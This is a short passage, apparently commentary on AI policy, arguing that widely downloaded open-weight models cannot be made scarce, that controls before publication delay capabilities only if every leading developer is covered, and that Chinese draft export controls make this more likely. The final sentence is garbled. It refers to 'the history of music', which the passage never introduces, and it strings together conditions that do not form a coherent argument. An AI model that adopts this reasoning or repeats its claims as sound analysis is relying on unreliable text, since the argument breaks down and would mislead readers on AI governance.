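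No government will make a popular model hard to obtain once its weights have been widely downloaded. Controls before publication can still delay new capabilities, but only if they cover every leading developer. China's draft export controls make that somewhat more likely. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (Jamison, 2026) had cited reports of such plans in July. If China and the United States both enforce such controls, open models will probably fall further behind closed ones. The prediction about downloaded models relies too much on the history of music if a ban makes one scarce within a year, when nothing better has replaced it, or if outside researchers still cannot remove the safeguards inside published weights after a year of trying.
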